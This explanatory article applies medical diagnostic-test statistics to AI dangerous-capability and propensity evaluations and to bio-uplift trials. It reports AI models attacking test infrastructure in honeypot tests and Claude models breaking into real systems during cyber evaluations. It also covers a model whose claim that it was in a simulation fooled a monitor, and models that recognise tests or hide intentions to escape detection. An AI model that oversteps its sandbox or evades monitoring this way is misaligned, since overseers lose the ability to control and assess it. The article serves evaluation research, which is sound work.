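# Spectrum bias in dangerous capability and propensity evaluations of AI models

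## Evaluations read as diagnostic tests

Spectrum bias, a term from medical statistics, is the mistake of relying on a diagnostic test's error rates from one group of patients when testing a different group. How often a test misses sick people or raises false alarms about healthy ones depends partly on who takes it. The same mistake is possible with artificial intelligence. Companies, government institutes and independent testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI model, to find out whether the model has dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies. They can check how often an evaluation is wrong only on existing models, and they then rely on it for models that are more capable or were trained differently.

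### What the evaluations look for

A capability evaluation measures the best performance testers can get from a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested whether its new model Astra could carry out serious cyberattacks. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy is to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. The testers worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so they built a second set from 20 recently disclosed ones, and there too it did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and chained them into working break-ins. OpenAI concluded that Astra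 had reached the Critical level.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. To test this, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and added a honeypot, a tempting target outside the task. A model could try to solve the assigned problem or attack the security infrastructure around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

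Capability and propensity results can move in opposite directions, as they did for Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but, on this test, less inclined to misuse its abilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a perfectly obedient model is still dangerous if it obeys a criminal.

These results affect how AI models are released. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added safeguards, and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Outside testing can also change a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of a later Astra, with its external biology filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. Bengio, Kankanhalli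 and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. They add that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behavior.

### The two-by-two table

Medicine has a settled vocabulary for judging tests, and AI evaluations fit it fairly well. The *target condition* is what the test should find. The *index test* is the test whose accuracy is in question, and the *reference standard* is the best available way to establish whether the condition is present. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives the example of elbow fracture, where the index test is checking whether the patient can straighten the arm and the reference standard is an X-ray.

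With AI, the test is often much further removed from the condition. SecureBio gave the later Astra a virology exam, and it scored about 61% against an expert baseline of 21.6%. But an exam score can't establish whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is the condition of interest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, recommends proxy tasks that give strong evidence about this, because nobody can ethically watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI. A trial with real people in a laboratory comes closer to a reference standard. CSIS describes one with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work, although models from that year were already beating experts on a variety of written tests.

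The word *threshold* has two easily confused uses here. OpenAI's Critical level is a threshold in the target condition, meaning that it sets how much ability counts as dangerous. The other kind of threshold is a test's cut-off, the score at which the tester declares a positive result. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, an AI judge read each conversation four times, and at first a single flag was enough to send the conversation to a clinician. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could handle, so the researchers raised the cut-off to three flags in four runs.

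Some results are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. In August, before its fuller testing, OpenAI had said only that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this was enough to slow the model's development. OpenAI in effect counted an uncertain result as a positive. This choice is defensible, but it changes the test's error rates, because the same scores would have counted as a negative under a more relaxed policy.

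If a test either flags or clears each model, four outcomes are possible, because the model may be dangerous or harmless in either case. Suppose an evaluator runs a test on 100 models and knows from a reference standard that 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 18 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 26 |
| Test clears the model | 2 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 74 |
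| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of dangerous models that the test flags | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | share of harmless models that the test clears | 72/80 = 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged models that are dangerous | 18/26 = 0.69 |
| Negative predictive value | share of cleared models that are harmless | 72/74 = 0.97 |
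| Positive likelihood ratio | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 0.90/0.10 = 9 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.80 |

Youden's J is 0 for a worthless test and 1 for a perfect one. Machine-learning papers use other names for some of these quantities. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), for example, calls sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a test when true cases are rare. Kohn and colleagues point out that if one person in a thousand has a disease, a test that always comes out negative is 99.9% accurate.

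Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the table, so they do not depend on the proportion of dangerous to harmless models. The predictive values are calculated within rows, so they do depend on the *prevalence*, the share of true cases, which is 20% in the example. If the same test is applied to 1,000 models of which 2% are dangerous, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models are dangerous, and the positive predictive value drops from 0.69 to about 0.16. Likelihood ratios give the same answer in fewer steps. The odds before the test are 20 to 980, and a flag multiplies them by 9, giving odds of 180 to 980, or a probability of about 0.16.

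That fall is a matter of arithmetic, and anyone with a rough estimate of the prevalence can correct for it. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90 in the new population, which is much harder to determine.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti for the view that a model which cannot do the tasks in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while a model which can do them is not necessarily dangerous. In the terms of the table, he trusts the negative predictive value and doubts the positive one. The negative predictive value can be trusted only if sensitivity stays high. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to worry about sensitivity, because the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

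### Whole models and single transcripts

The table above counts models, but many error rates in the AI literature count *transcripts*, the records of single conversations or runs. An error rate for one unit tells us very little about the error rate for the other, because "Is this model dangerous?" and "Is this answer a lie?" are different target conditions with different reference standards. *Beyond Simulations*, for example, used transcripts when it compared its AI judge with clinicians who had read a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts.

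An investigation published in 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes false negatives for both units, the whole model and the transcript. Four Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations because a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its audits before release, a false negative about a whole model. To look for further cases, it screened about 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. It also tried its newer monitors on the transcripts of three of the incidents. One type would have given a false negative on the transcript of the most worrying incident, because the model had insisted in its written reasoning that everything was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

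A lie detector can be accurate on individual transcripts and still classify models poorly. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 0.99 per transcript, and a tester runs it over 1,000 transcripts from an entirely honest model. It will raise about ten false alarms. If the tester judges a model dishonest whenever any transcript is flagged, specificity at the level of models is practically zero. Sensitivity at that level can also be very low. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of misbehaving at all in 1,000, so even a perfect detector would miss it about 90% of the time. A trial of the detector on 10,000 transcripts from five models has a large sample for estimating accuracy on transcripts, but a sample of only five for estimating accuracy on models.

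Propensity scores fall between the levels. The 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of runs, so to judge the model, someone has to decide what share is unacceptable. The share also depends on which situations the testers chose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes single summary scores for this reason, because they change with the mix of situations in the benchmark.

### How medicine met the problem

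In the 1970s physicians had high hopes for a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), which is often raised in people with bowel cancer, but the test performed poorly in ordinary populations. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested stored blood from 956 older residents of an Australian town and followed their health records for four years. Of the 44 who had tested positive, six died of cancers linked to CEA, and an examination of 21 who still seemed well found two more cases. Among the 912 who had tested negative, 18 developed such cancers. The test had therefore missed roughly two cancers in three, and most of its positives were false, some probably because of smoking, since 15 of the 44 were heavy smokers.

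Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests were introduced with optimism and later judged to have no value. They reviewed a series of published investigations, mainly of CEA and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, and found two faults. Investigators had tried the tests on too narrow a range of both sick and well patients, which made the tests look better than they were. They had also often failed to prevent the test reading and the final diagnosis from influencing each other.

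The first fault became known as spectrum bias. It arises because "sick" and "well" are both mixed groups. The sick range from obvious to subtle cases, and the well include both plainly healthy people and those with a confusingly similar illness. The make-up of these groups is called the *case mix* or spectrum. *Early Assessment of Colorectal Cancer by Quantifying Circulating Tumor Cells*, a much later study of 90 patients, reported that the sensitivity of CEA was 29% for early-stage colorectal cancer and 60% for the most advanced stage. A trial that recruits mainly advanced cases will therefore report a higher sensitivity than the test has in a screening clinic.

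Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use a hypothetical example to distinguish the spectrum effect from the effect of prevalence. A family doctor finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from the orthopedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with such symptoms have an infection. For these patients, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and a 50% chance using the second's. Both calculations use the same prevalence, so the difference comes entirely from the change in sensitivity and specificity.

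Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term spectrum *effect*, because the variation between groups is real and need not come from a mistake. *Bias* arises when someone applies an accuracy figure from one mix of patients to a different mix. People still do this despite decades of warnings. *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* attributes the failure of most promising new cancer tests to poor performance in the low-prevalence populations where doctors would use them.

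### The transfer argument

Anyone who relies on an evaluation's known error rates when judging a new model is reasoning, usually without spelling it out, like this:

1. Evaluators measured the test's sensitivity and specificity correctly on today's models.
2. Those figures belong to the test itself, or else the new models are like today's in everything that affects the figures.
3. So the figures hold for the new models.

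The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt about it must be about one of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current models, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the results of its alignment assessment. In diagnostic terms, the earlier models provide an estimate of prevalence, and the assessment is an index test whose negative result is reassuring only to the extent that its sensitivity is known.

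Premise 1 is weaker if the reference standard, the method for establishing the truth about today's models, is fallible, because the measured error rates will then be wrong. Kohn and colleagues expect this to usually make the test look better than it is, because the test and the reference standard tend to miss the same subtle cases. Verification bias also threatens this premise. It arises when the test result determines which models get the reference standard. If only flagged models receive a full investigation, the dangerous models that the test cleared are never counted, and sensitivity looks higher than it is. Anthropic learned what its audits had missed by going back through the logs of models it had already assessed.

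Case mix undermines the first half of premise 2, which says that error rates are a property of the test. The medical evidence is hard to reconcile with that claim, so a defender of the argument is better off relying on the second half, which says that the new models are sufficiently like the old. Population shift threatens that half. The *reference population*, the models on which evaluators measured the error rates, often consists partly of models deliberately trained to misbehave, and the next generation may differ from it in ability, in training and in how readily it recognizes a test. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Test recognition is already a practical difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of it in Claude 4.6 that it declined to treat its results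 as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

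## Why error rates depend on the mix of cases

The share of sick people who test positive, called the test's sensitivity, varies between groups by more than chance, because most diseases come in degrees and most tests are imprecise. For a long time, doctors instead thought of error rates as properties of the test itself. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes this view to Ledley and Lusted, two early writers on the logic of diagnosis. They thought sensitivity and specificity depended on how a disease works in the body and not on which population doctors test.

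### Errors near the cut-off

Diabetes is a convenient example because doctors define it by a number. Usher-Smith and colleagues set the threshold at a true fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. A blood test only estimates the true value. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, and the doctor calls any reading of 7.0 or more positive. Someone whose true glucose is exactly 7.0 is then equally likely to test positive or negative. The test misses 16% of people at 7.5, about 2% at 8.0 and practically nobody at 9.0. Likewise, it wrongly flags 16% of people at 6.5 and almost nobody at 5.0.

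If x is a sick person's true value, c the cut-off and σ the standard deviation of the error, the chance of a miss is Φ((c − x)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the test has a different miss rate at each level of severity. A published sensitivity is one minus the average of those rates over the sick people who happened to be in the study.

Usher-Smith and colleagues list sources of error besides imprecise measurement, including human judgment, as when a radiologist reads a scan, and other illnesses that affect the same marker. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that doctors measure to diagnose heart failure, can also be high in people with kidney failure. Someone with kidney failure but without heart failure can therefore test positive even if the laboratory measures the hormone perfectly.

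Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations to show how much the number of people near the cut-off affects a test's accuracy. In one, the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, with many people near the cut-off. In the other, it had two humps, with fewer people near the cut-off, as can happen when researchers recruit sick subjects from a hospital and healthy ones from the community. With 20% of people sick in both populations, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the first, against 98% and 99% in the second. Since prevalence was the same, the whole difference came from how many people were near the cut-off.

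### The weighted average

A tester can divide the true cases into groups, or *strata*, by how obvious they are. The overall sensitivity is then the average of the sensitivities in the strata, weighted by the share of true cases in each:

Sensitivity = w₁Se₁ + w₂Se₂ + … + wₖSeₖ

Here Se₁ is the share of cases in the first stratum that the test flags, w₁ is that stratum's share of all true cases, and the weights add up to 1. Specificity follows the same formula, using strata of non-cases and the share of each that the test clears.

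In the following invented example, the same test meets two different mixes.

| | Test's success rate | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle cases | 0.50 flagged | 10% of cases | 60% of cases |
| Moderate cases | 0.80 flagged | 20% | 30% |
| Blatant cases | 0.98 flagged | 70% | 10% |
| **Sensitivity** | | **0.90** | **0.64** |
| Plain non-cases | 0.95 cleared | 90% of non-cases | 50% of non-cases |
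| Confusable non-cases | 0.70 cleared | 10% | 50% |
| **Specificity** | | **0.93** | **0.83** |

For the first mix, sensitivity is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.896. For the second, it is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.638. The test is equally sensitive to each kind of case in both mixes, but it misses 10% of all cases in the first and 36% in the second. Youden's J falls from 0.82 to 0.46, and the positive likelihood ratio from about 12 to below 4. If 2% of the population has the condition, a positive result has a 20% chance of being correct in the first mix and a 7% chance in the second.

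Under the formula, sensitivity in this example stays between 0.50, the rate for the hardest stratum, and 0.98, the rate for the easiest, whatever the mix of cases. These limits hold only if the rates within the strata stay the same and every kind of case in the new population was also in the test.

Specificity is calculated only from non-cases, so a few that are easily mistaken for cases can lower it noticeably. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of BNP in emergency patients who were short of breath. Among the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart problem but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their average BNP was about three times that of the other 770. Specificity was 76% with these patients included and would have been about 82% without them, so only about one in ten of the 72 can have tested negative.

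### Evidence from medicine

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues, 1992) shows the effect within a single hospital study of a urine dipstick test for infection. The study included 366 consecutive adults in an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic whose clinicians wanted to confirm or rule out a urinary infection. The dipstick reacts to an enzyme from white blood cells and to nitrite, which some bacteria produce. A bacterial culture was the reference standard. Before either test, the clinicians recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection, and the laboratory staff did not see these notes.

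Clinicians put the probability of infection above 50% for 107 patients, who had many typical symptoms. The dipstick caught 92% of infections in this group and 56% among the other 259 patients. Both groups had the same dipstick, criterion for a positive result and laboratory, and a patient's symptoms could not have affected how the staff read the sticks. The mix of patients is therefore the natural explanation for the difference, although errors in the cultures could also have contributed.

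The Papanicolaou smear, a test for abnormal cells in the cervix, shows how an average can hide such a difference. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalyzed data on 1,781 women. Some came for a routine smear, and others were referred to a clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. Every woman had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, followed by a biopsy if it showed anything suspicious. The last row of the table applies the weighted-average formula to the paper's figures.

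| Setting | Women | With disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 70 | 70% | 94% |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 285 | 93% | 60% |
| Both together | 1,781 | 355 | 88% | 90% |

Four-fifths of the diseased women came from the referral clinic, so the combined sensitivity is close to that clinic's figure. Most of the healthy women came from screening, which pulls the combined specificity toward the screening figure. Together, the combined figures make the test look too good and match neither setting. A doctor who relied on them in a screening program would expect to miss 12% of cases but would actually miss 30%. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, raises the same problem for family doctors, who need to know how a test performs in a patient's own subgroup but usually find only an average across a broad population.

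To find out how common such shifts are, researchers have compared studies of the same test in populations with different prevalence. A difference in prevalence can indicate a different mix of cases, since a clinic that sees more disease often sees more advanced disease. One such comparison, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, covered 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses. Prevalence had a statistically significant link with sensitivity, specificity or both in eight of the meta-analyses. The estimated sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis.

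The meta-analysis of CT scans for blood clots in the lung found one of the larger effects. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Across all 23 meta-analyses, specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, while sensitivity had no consistent trend. This suggests that the populations differed mainly in the people who didn't have the condition.

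A later and much larger analysis of 6,909 studies, from 552 meta-analyses, found that sensitivity tended to rise with prevalence and specificity tended to fall. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test would correctly flag a sick person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds that it would correctly clear a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. For a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in the lowest quarter, these ratios imply 0.85 and 0.81 in the highest. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the data had explicitly discussed the spectrum effect.

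### How much of the trend is real

Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, doubt that these trends show what they appear to show. They simulated 10,000 accuracy studies of 500 people each, with prevalence between 10% and 90%, and correlated the prevalence and accuracy that each study would have reported. In their spectrum-effect scenario, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80 in one subgroup and 0.90 in the other, and the sizes of the subgroups varied between studies. With a perfect reference standard, prevalence had almost no correlation with sensitivity (−0.004) or specificity (−0.003).

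In simulations with no spectrum effect, an imperfect reference standard produced strong correlations between prevalence and apparent accuracy, about 0.86 for sensitivity and between −0.94 and −0.98 for specificity. Where a disease is rare, many of the people whom the reference standard labels sick are healthy, and when the index test correctly clears them, the result counts as a miss. In one simulated setting, the index test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, and the reference standard catches 80% of cases and clears 95% of non-cases. As the share of people who are sick rises from 10% to 90%, the apparent sensitivity rises from 0.61 to 0.89 and the apparent specificity falls from 0.88 to 0.38.

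These changes go in the same directions as the trends in the 6,909 studies, so we can't tell from those trends how much is due to the mix of patients. Contaminated samples could also have affected the dipstick result. If some positive cultures came from contamination, they would make up a larger share of the apparent infections among patients with few symptoms, and the dipstick would seem to miss more infections in that group.

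The spectrum effect produced no correlation with prevalence because Lu and colleagues chose the subgroup sizes independently of prevalence, but the test's accuracy still differed from one simulated study to the next. They then ran a scenario that they call confounding, in which the trait that lowered accuracy also raised the risk of disease. This produced correlations of about −0.6 between prevalence and both measures of accuracy, even with a perfect reference standard. Their real-life example is HIV, which makes children more likely to develop tuberculosis and also weakens the immune reaction that the tuberculin skin test detects.

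Under these definitions, much of what other writers call the spectrum effect would count as confounding, because they assume that severity and prevalence rise together. The simulations therefore don't contradict the weighted-average mechanism, but they do show that prevalence is a poor proxy for case mix. The mix can change while prevalence stays the same, and prevalence can correlate with measured accuracy for reasons unrelated to the mix.

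The direction of a change is also hard to predict. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used 156 studies to compare the accuracy of 13 tests before and after patients were referred to a specialist. All seven of the signs and symptoms it examined were more sensitive before referral, although the margins of error overlapped for six of them. The difference was 30 percentage points for coughing fits as a sign of whooping cough. The usual expectation is that sensitivity rises after referral, because the sick patients are sicker, and specificity falls, because the healthy ones resemble them more closely.

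Vijfschagt and colleagues found no universal pattern, and the direction of the difference varied among laboratory tests too. Rapid influenza tests were 21 percentage points more sensitive before referral than after it, while a stool test for bowel disease was 7 to 11 points less sensitive, depending on its cut-off. Besides their patients, settings can differ in clinicians' skill and in the reference standard.

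### Other changes that look similar

A new mix of cases is one of several changes that can alter a test's results, and they are easy to confuse.

| What changes | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone, with the mix within cases and non-cases fixed | same | same |
| The tester lowers the test's cut-off | rises | falls |
| Someone lowers the level that counts as having the condition | usually falls | usually rises |
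| More of the cases are subtle and more of the non-cases are confusable | falls | falls |

A change in prevalence alone affects only the predictive values, which can be corrected simply from the two-by-two table. A change in the definition of the condition can also change sensitivity and specificity, because it moves cases from one column of that table to the other. For example, the first mix from the invented example would give 20 dangerous and 80 harmless models in a group of 100. Eight of the harmless models are confusable, and the test flags 30% of models like them. If these eight are just below the ability threshold for "dangerous" and a regulator lowers the threshold to include them, sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.73 and specificity rises from 0.93 to 0.95, although the models and the test have not changed.

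If sensitivity and specificity fall together, a different cut-off cannot be the whole explanation, because moving the cut-off raises one while lowering the other. If they move in opposite directions, either the cut-off or the mix of cases could be the cause. Usher-Smith and colleagues showed this by shifting a whole simulated population toward higher values of the trait. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, just as they would with a lower cut-off.

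Both causes seem to have affected the results of the smear study. The pathologists who made the routine readings knew each woman's history. When two pathologists reread the smears without that knowledge and settled their disagreements, the difference in sensitivity between the two settings shrank from 23 to 14 percentage points, and the difference in specificity from 34 to 15. Elie and Coste attribute the change to information bias, meaning that knowing the history had influenced the routine readings. In effect, the routine readers had used a lower cut-off for women from the referral clinic.

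### When variation is a bias

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a figure from a narrow group of patients is correct for that group. So if *bias* means applying a figure to the wrong mix, a study that reports each stratum separately is not biased, and the dipstick's 92% and 56% are both correct, each for its own group of patients.

Elie and Coste define bias differently, as variation in sensitivity or specificity that also changes the likelihood ratios, since the doctor would then calculate the wrong probability of disease. In the routine readings, they found that a woman's age affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity without biasing it, whereas the clinic she attended affected them and also biased the test. This distinction is hard to maintain for a test with only two results, because the two likelihood ratios together determine the specificity, which equals (LR₊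 − 1)/(LR₊ − LR₋), and the sensitivity follows from it. If either error rate really changes, at least one likelihood ratio must change too.

A study can therefore find an effect without a bias, in their sense, merely because it could not detect the change in the likelihood ratios. For the routine readings, the positive likelihood ratio was 11.7 in women under 35 and 6.8 in older women, but their analysis did not find the difference significant. The likelihood ratios are more useful as a measure of how much harm a misapplied figure does.

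Reporting by stratum is a good remedy where feasible, but it requires many cases. If a trial includes 20 dangerous models in the first mix from the example, only two of them are subtle. With a true detection rate of 0.50, the test has a 25% chance of catching both and a 25% chance of catching neither, so the trial provides almost no information about the stratum that matters most in the second mix. Anyone using the figures must also know which stratum a new case belongs to. A doctor can usually ask about symptoms, but an evaluator may have no equivalent for a new AI model.

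### Subtle, blatant and confusable AI models

AI models have no scale as well defined as blood glucose, so someone has to decide what makes a case subtle or blatant. That decision should not depend on the evaluation's result. If "subtle" meant "missed by this test", the sensitivity for subtle cases would be zero by definition and would be useless for prediction. The clinicians in the dipstick study avoided this circularity by recording symptoms before anyone ran the test.

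For a capability evaluation, two natural measures are how far a model's best performance exceeds the dangerous level and how much *elicitation* it takes to reach that performance. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A blatant case might build working cyberattacks after a plain request, while a subtle case might do so only after weeks of work by specialists, or barely reach the dangerous level. A plain non-case fails even the easy tasks, while a confusable one passes written tests, perhaps because the answers were in its training data, but can't give much practical help.

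The relevant features in a propensity evaluation are how often a model misbehaves, in how wide a range of situations, and how openly. A model that attacks the test infrastructure in more than half of its runs is a blatant case, while one that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, or only when it believes nobody is watching, is a subtle one. A confusable non-case does something that looks like misconduct for an innocent reason, such as misunderstanding an ambiguous instruction. For a lie detector applied to single transcripts, an honest mistake is a confusable non-case, and a correct answer to an easy question is a plain non-case.

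The medical comparison can mislead in one respect, because more dangerous AI models are not necessarily easier to detect. An advanced tumor is usually both more dangerous than an early one and easier to find, so doctors can often use severity as a rough guide to how easy a disease will be to detect. But a very capable model that conceals its intentions could be far more dangerous than a clumsy one that attacks its test environment openly, and also much harder to detect. An evaluation could therefore have low sensitivity in a population made up of the most dangerous models.

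## The reference standard and how anyone knows the true answer

A tester needs dangerous models to measure an evaluation's sensitivity and harmless ones to measure its specificity, and must know which are which from something other than the evaluation itself. Doctors can often use a biopsy or a culture, but AI has no equivalent, so evaluators rely on substitutes. For capabilities, they compare what people achieve with and without a model, or they hide a known ability inside a model and see whether testers can recover it. For propensities, they need examples of misconduct with trustworthy labels, which are much harder to get.

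### What people can do with a model

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful *uplift* as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, beyond what search engines and other ordinary tools provide. It recommends at least three groups in every trial: people without AI, the AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone group shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's output. The paper's main measure is U, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has created a new ability.

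The largest laboratory trial, the one CSIS described, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

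The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

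A trial like this is itself a test, and its sensitivity is its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were lower. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore miss nearly two-thirds of models that were this helpful.

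The trial gives stronger evidence about large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making trials big enough to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval for the core tasks is only a 2.6-fold increase. So the mid-2025 models are fairly well established as non-cases if "dangerous" means fivefold uplift for novices, but their status is still unknown if it means a doubling.

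### The same models in written tests

In written tests, the same generation of models looked far more dangerous. The evaluation organization METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the laboratory trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They randomly assigned 47 participants with a technical background to work with or without AI, and the other ten alternated between the two. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were all available in the laboratory trial too.

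| Study | Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology troubleshooting exam | 5% | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human pathogen exam | 10% | 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long virology design task | 58% | 53% |

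Novices with AI did better than experts without it on both exams in the table, but not on the design task, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the key scientific paper. Overall, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy rose by a somewhat smaller factor.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study, and a ratio for exam answers does measure something different from a ratio for finished laboratory work. Still, the two studies point to different conclusions about the same models, and the laboratory result surprised people who knew the benchmark scores. Before that result was released, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity and virology experts, along with superforecasters (people with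 an exceptional record of prediction), for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents expected completion rates of about 12% without AI and 27% with it.

One explanation for the gap is that written tests leave out manual skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills like sterile technique or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Another explanation is that experts write benchmark questions in expert terms, whereas novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the other group.

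Novices may also have got less help from the models than the models could provide. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, and in the on-screen study the AI alone often did better than novices using it. METR points out that an uplift trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may underestimate what people could do after months of practice or with better tools. However, Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of AI were not significantly better at growing cells.

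Whether the benchmarks were wrong therefore depends on the target condition. If that condition is "enables untrained people to do this laboratory work within eight weeks", the exam scores probably gave a false positive for the mid-2025 models. If it is instead "could substantially help someone who had learned to use it well", the trial may have given a false negative.

### Trials that stop at a written plan

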